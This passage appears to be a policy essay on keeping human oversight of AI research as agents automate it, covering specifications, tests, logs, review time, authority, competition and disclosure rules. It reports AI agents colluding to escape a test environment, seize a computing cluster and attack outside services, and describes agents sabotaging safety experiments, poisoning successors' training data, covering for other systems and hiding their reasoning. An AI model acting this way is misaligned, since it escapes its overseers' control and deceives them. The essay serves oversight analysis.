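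The instruction "make this training run cheaper without hurting performance" doesn't specify which kind of performance matters. An agent could keep the test scores steady while making the model worse at refusing dangerous requests, which nobody had thought to test. A colleague or a good agent might ask what the researcher meant, but no language standard defines which reading is correct.

An agent may also respond differently to the same instruction on another day, so a researcher who checks one of its programs and finds it sound has only weak evidence that the next one will be.

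The most serious difference is that an agent may pursue something other than what people asked for. A faulty compiler can produce a wrong program, but it does not adapt its errors to avoid the programmer's tests. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank) reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents with unwanted goals could sabotage research by falsifying safety experiments, planting unwanted goals in the data used to train the next model, or failing to report another system's harmful behaviour when asked to grade it.

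The strongest argument for the comparison is that people could control agents by checking their results, most simply with tests. If an agent claims to have made a program faster, a researcher can time the new version and compare its output with the old version's without reading the code.

Machine-checked proofs go further than testing because they cover every possible input. An agent can write both the program and the proof, and a small, separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the agent. But somebody still has to state correctly what the proof should establish. Suppose a researcher asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The researcher also has to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input. A correct specification is easy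 to write for sorting, but nobody knows how to write one for "this model will not deceive its users".

Complete logs are the third part of the case. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave a much fuller record than people do, including their written reasoning and the model's internal activity. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not tolerate. With a full record, investigators could reconstruct exactly what an agent did to an experiment, which is often impossible with a human researcher.

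However, the record may be getting less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Without that reasoning, a log would still show that an agent had removed 40 examples from a dataset, but it might not show whether the agent did so because they were faulty or because they would have exposed a flaw in its results.

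The comparison with compilers works best for tasks where researchers can say precisely what they want and test whether they got it, such as making code run faster. For work such as deciding whether a new model is safe, somebody still has to understand the evidence.

### Time to act

A reviewer who can understand a flaw may still find it too late. Suppose a team needs ten working days to evaluate a new training method. If people need 20 days to build the next method on top of it, they will be only halfway through when the evaluation is finished. If agents can build each new method in five days, they will have added two more by the time the evaluation is finished, and abandoning the first will mean abandoning all three.

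Toner and colleagues expect automated AI research to produce less that people can readily understand, and competition between companies to leave people less time to study it.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic gave itself a little more time before using a new model to improve future ones. It will wait 14 days, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That is ten working days, just enough for the evaluation in the example above. If the evaluators find a flaw in that time, they can deal with it before the model influences its successors.

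The two-week wait is useful only if people spend it examining the model and the company extends it when they find something worrying. Some flaws will take longer than two weeks to notice. The wait also happens only once per model. Afterward, agents can work as fast as before, and people get no extra time to evaluate each method the agents produce.

### Authority and minimum human involvement

Many engineers can reject a change to a program, but few can halt a large training run or withdraw a model. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without human approval. If an agent can start a large training run on its own, reviewers can intervene only after it has started.

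In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would guarantee that someone stayed involved, but Clymer and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who approved each month's work without reading it would satisfy the wording.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more demanding standard. By the time agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they believe them to be safe. The developers should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust it.

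Their definition of "most" puts a company at the threshold when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. A company could reach that point without dismissing anyone, so a stable workforce wouldn't show that the standard isn't needed yet.

Governments could make some human involvement compulsory. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, draw up guidelines on how much human oversight automated research requires. IFP does not recommend enforcing them now, because it thinks companies and the government should first plan what they would do if AI began to improve very fast.

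The effect would depend on what the rules required. A rule that required a certain number of reviewers or hours would be easy to enforce and would protect jobs, but companies could satisfy it with people who approved everything. A rule that required reviewers to understand the research would do more to keep them in control of it, but someone would have to test their understanding. Comprehension audits are the most detailed proposal so far for such testing.

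### Competition and the cost of stopping

People with the authority to stop the work may choose not to. An employee who delays a release may hold up colleagues' work and reduce the value of their own shares, while people outside the company get most of the benefit of avoiding an accident. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if their leaders dislike losing oversight.

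Anthropic's recent delay is the best evidence that a company can resist this pressure. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

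The delay may reduce the risk only slightly relative to its cost. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. Anthropic's leaders made the decision, so it is little evidence of whether an ordinary reviewer could have stopped the training.

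### What disclosure could change

Transparency rules could give companies another reason to stop dangerous work, because outsiders would find out if they didn't. Current rules cover little of what happens inside companies. IFP says that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would require more. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models used only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on any internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

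IFP supports legally requiring companies to disclose incidents and how they manage the risks. It also wants companies to publish how much of their research AI does and how often people intervene, but would leave that voluntary. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which companies give sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. They also warn that strict legal duties could lead companies that now share information informally with officials to let their lawyers decide what to share.

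Employees could reveal problems that a company's official reports leave out. But most whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, and a company could lose control of its research without breaking any law. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest protections specifically for people at the leading AI companies, like those already in California's law.

Disclosure would help outsiders judge whether a company still controlled its research, but it would not by itself let them stop anything. It would have the most effect where a regulator, a customer or the company's own board had the power to act on the information.

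### If fewer people are needed

Today, the leaders of an AI company need the cooperation of hundreds or thousands of people who can object, refuse or resign. If automation left only the handful of decision-makers that Chan and colleagues worry about, most of that potential resistance would disappear.

Suppose a company is secretly building something dangerous, and each person who understands the project has a 2% chance of reporting it. If 300 people understand it and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.8%. If only ten people understand it, the chance is 18%.

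Having many people oversee AI research would not give them control over it if they didn't understand the work. The Mathematical Tables Project had hundreds of human computers, but they could not have objected to doing calculations for the atomic bomb because they didn't know what the calculations were for. If a company kept 1,000 reviewers but gave each a small, unexplained part of the work, they would be just as unable to object to its purpose.

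IFP adds that a company whose research sped up might keep its best models to itself and pull far ahead of everyone else, a risk it calls speculative but worth preparing for. Outsiders would then have trouble checking the company's work, even if it gave them access, because their own AI tools would be much weaker.

### Who decides how far to delegate

Arvind Narayanan is more optimistic. In the July keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he said that people "have agency over how AI gets deployed" and that nothing forces them to hand over control. He rejects the idea that society must accept companies run by AI and hope the AI has good aims. He thinks such companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, whatever their aims. He expects preventing this to take difficult political work and does not claim success is guaranteed.

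He applies the same principle to his own work. He tries not to use agents as black boxes that take a request and return a finished result, because he thinks people who do so gradually give up control. In science generally, he expects new jobs for people who study what AI has found and work out explanations that others can understand. Those jobs would also increase human control if companies waited for the explanations before acting on the results.

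His comparison with a crane operator assumes that people have similar control over research agents. A crane operator can see the load and stop the lift, and the crane has no part in deciding what to build. One reader of the keynote pointed out that crane operators also have regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance. People who direct research agents don't need a licence, and the agents increasingly propose what to do next.

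Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without people. The agents that AI companies use are general-purpose, and training a powerful new model is high-stakes work, so by his own rule people should stay closely involved in AI research.

An individual researcher can follow that rule, but a company that follows it alone may fall behind one that doesn't. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
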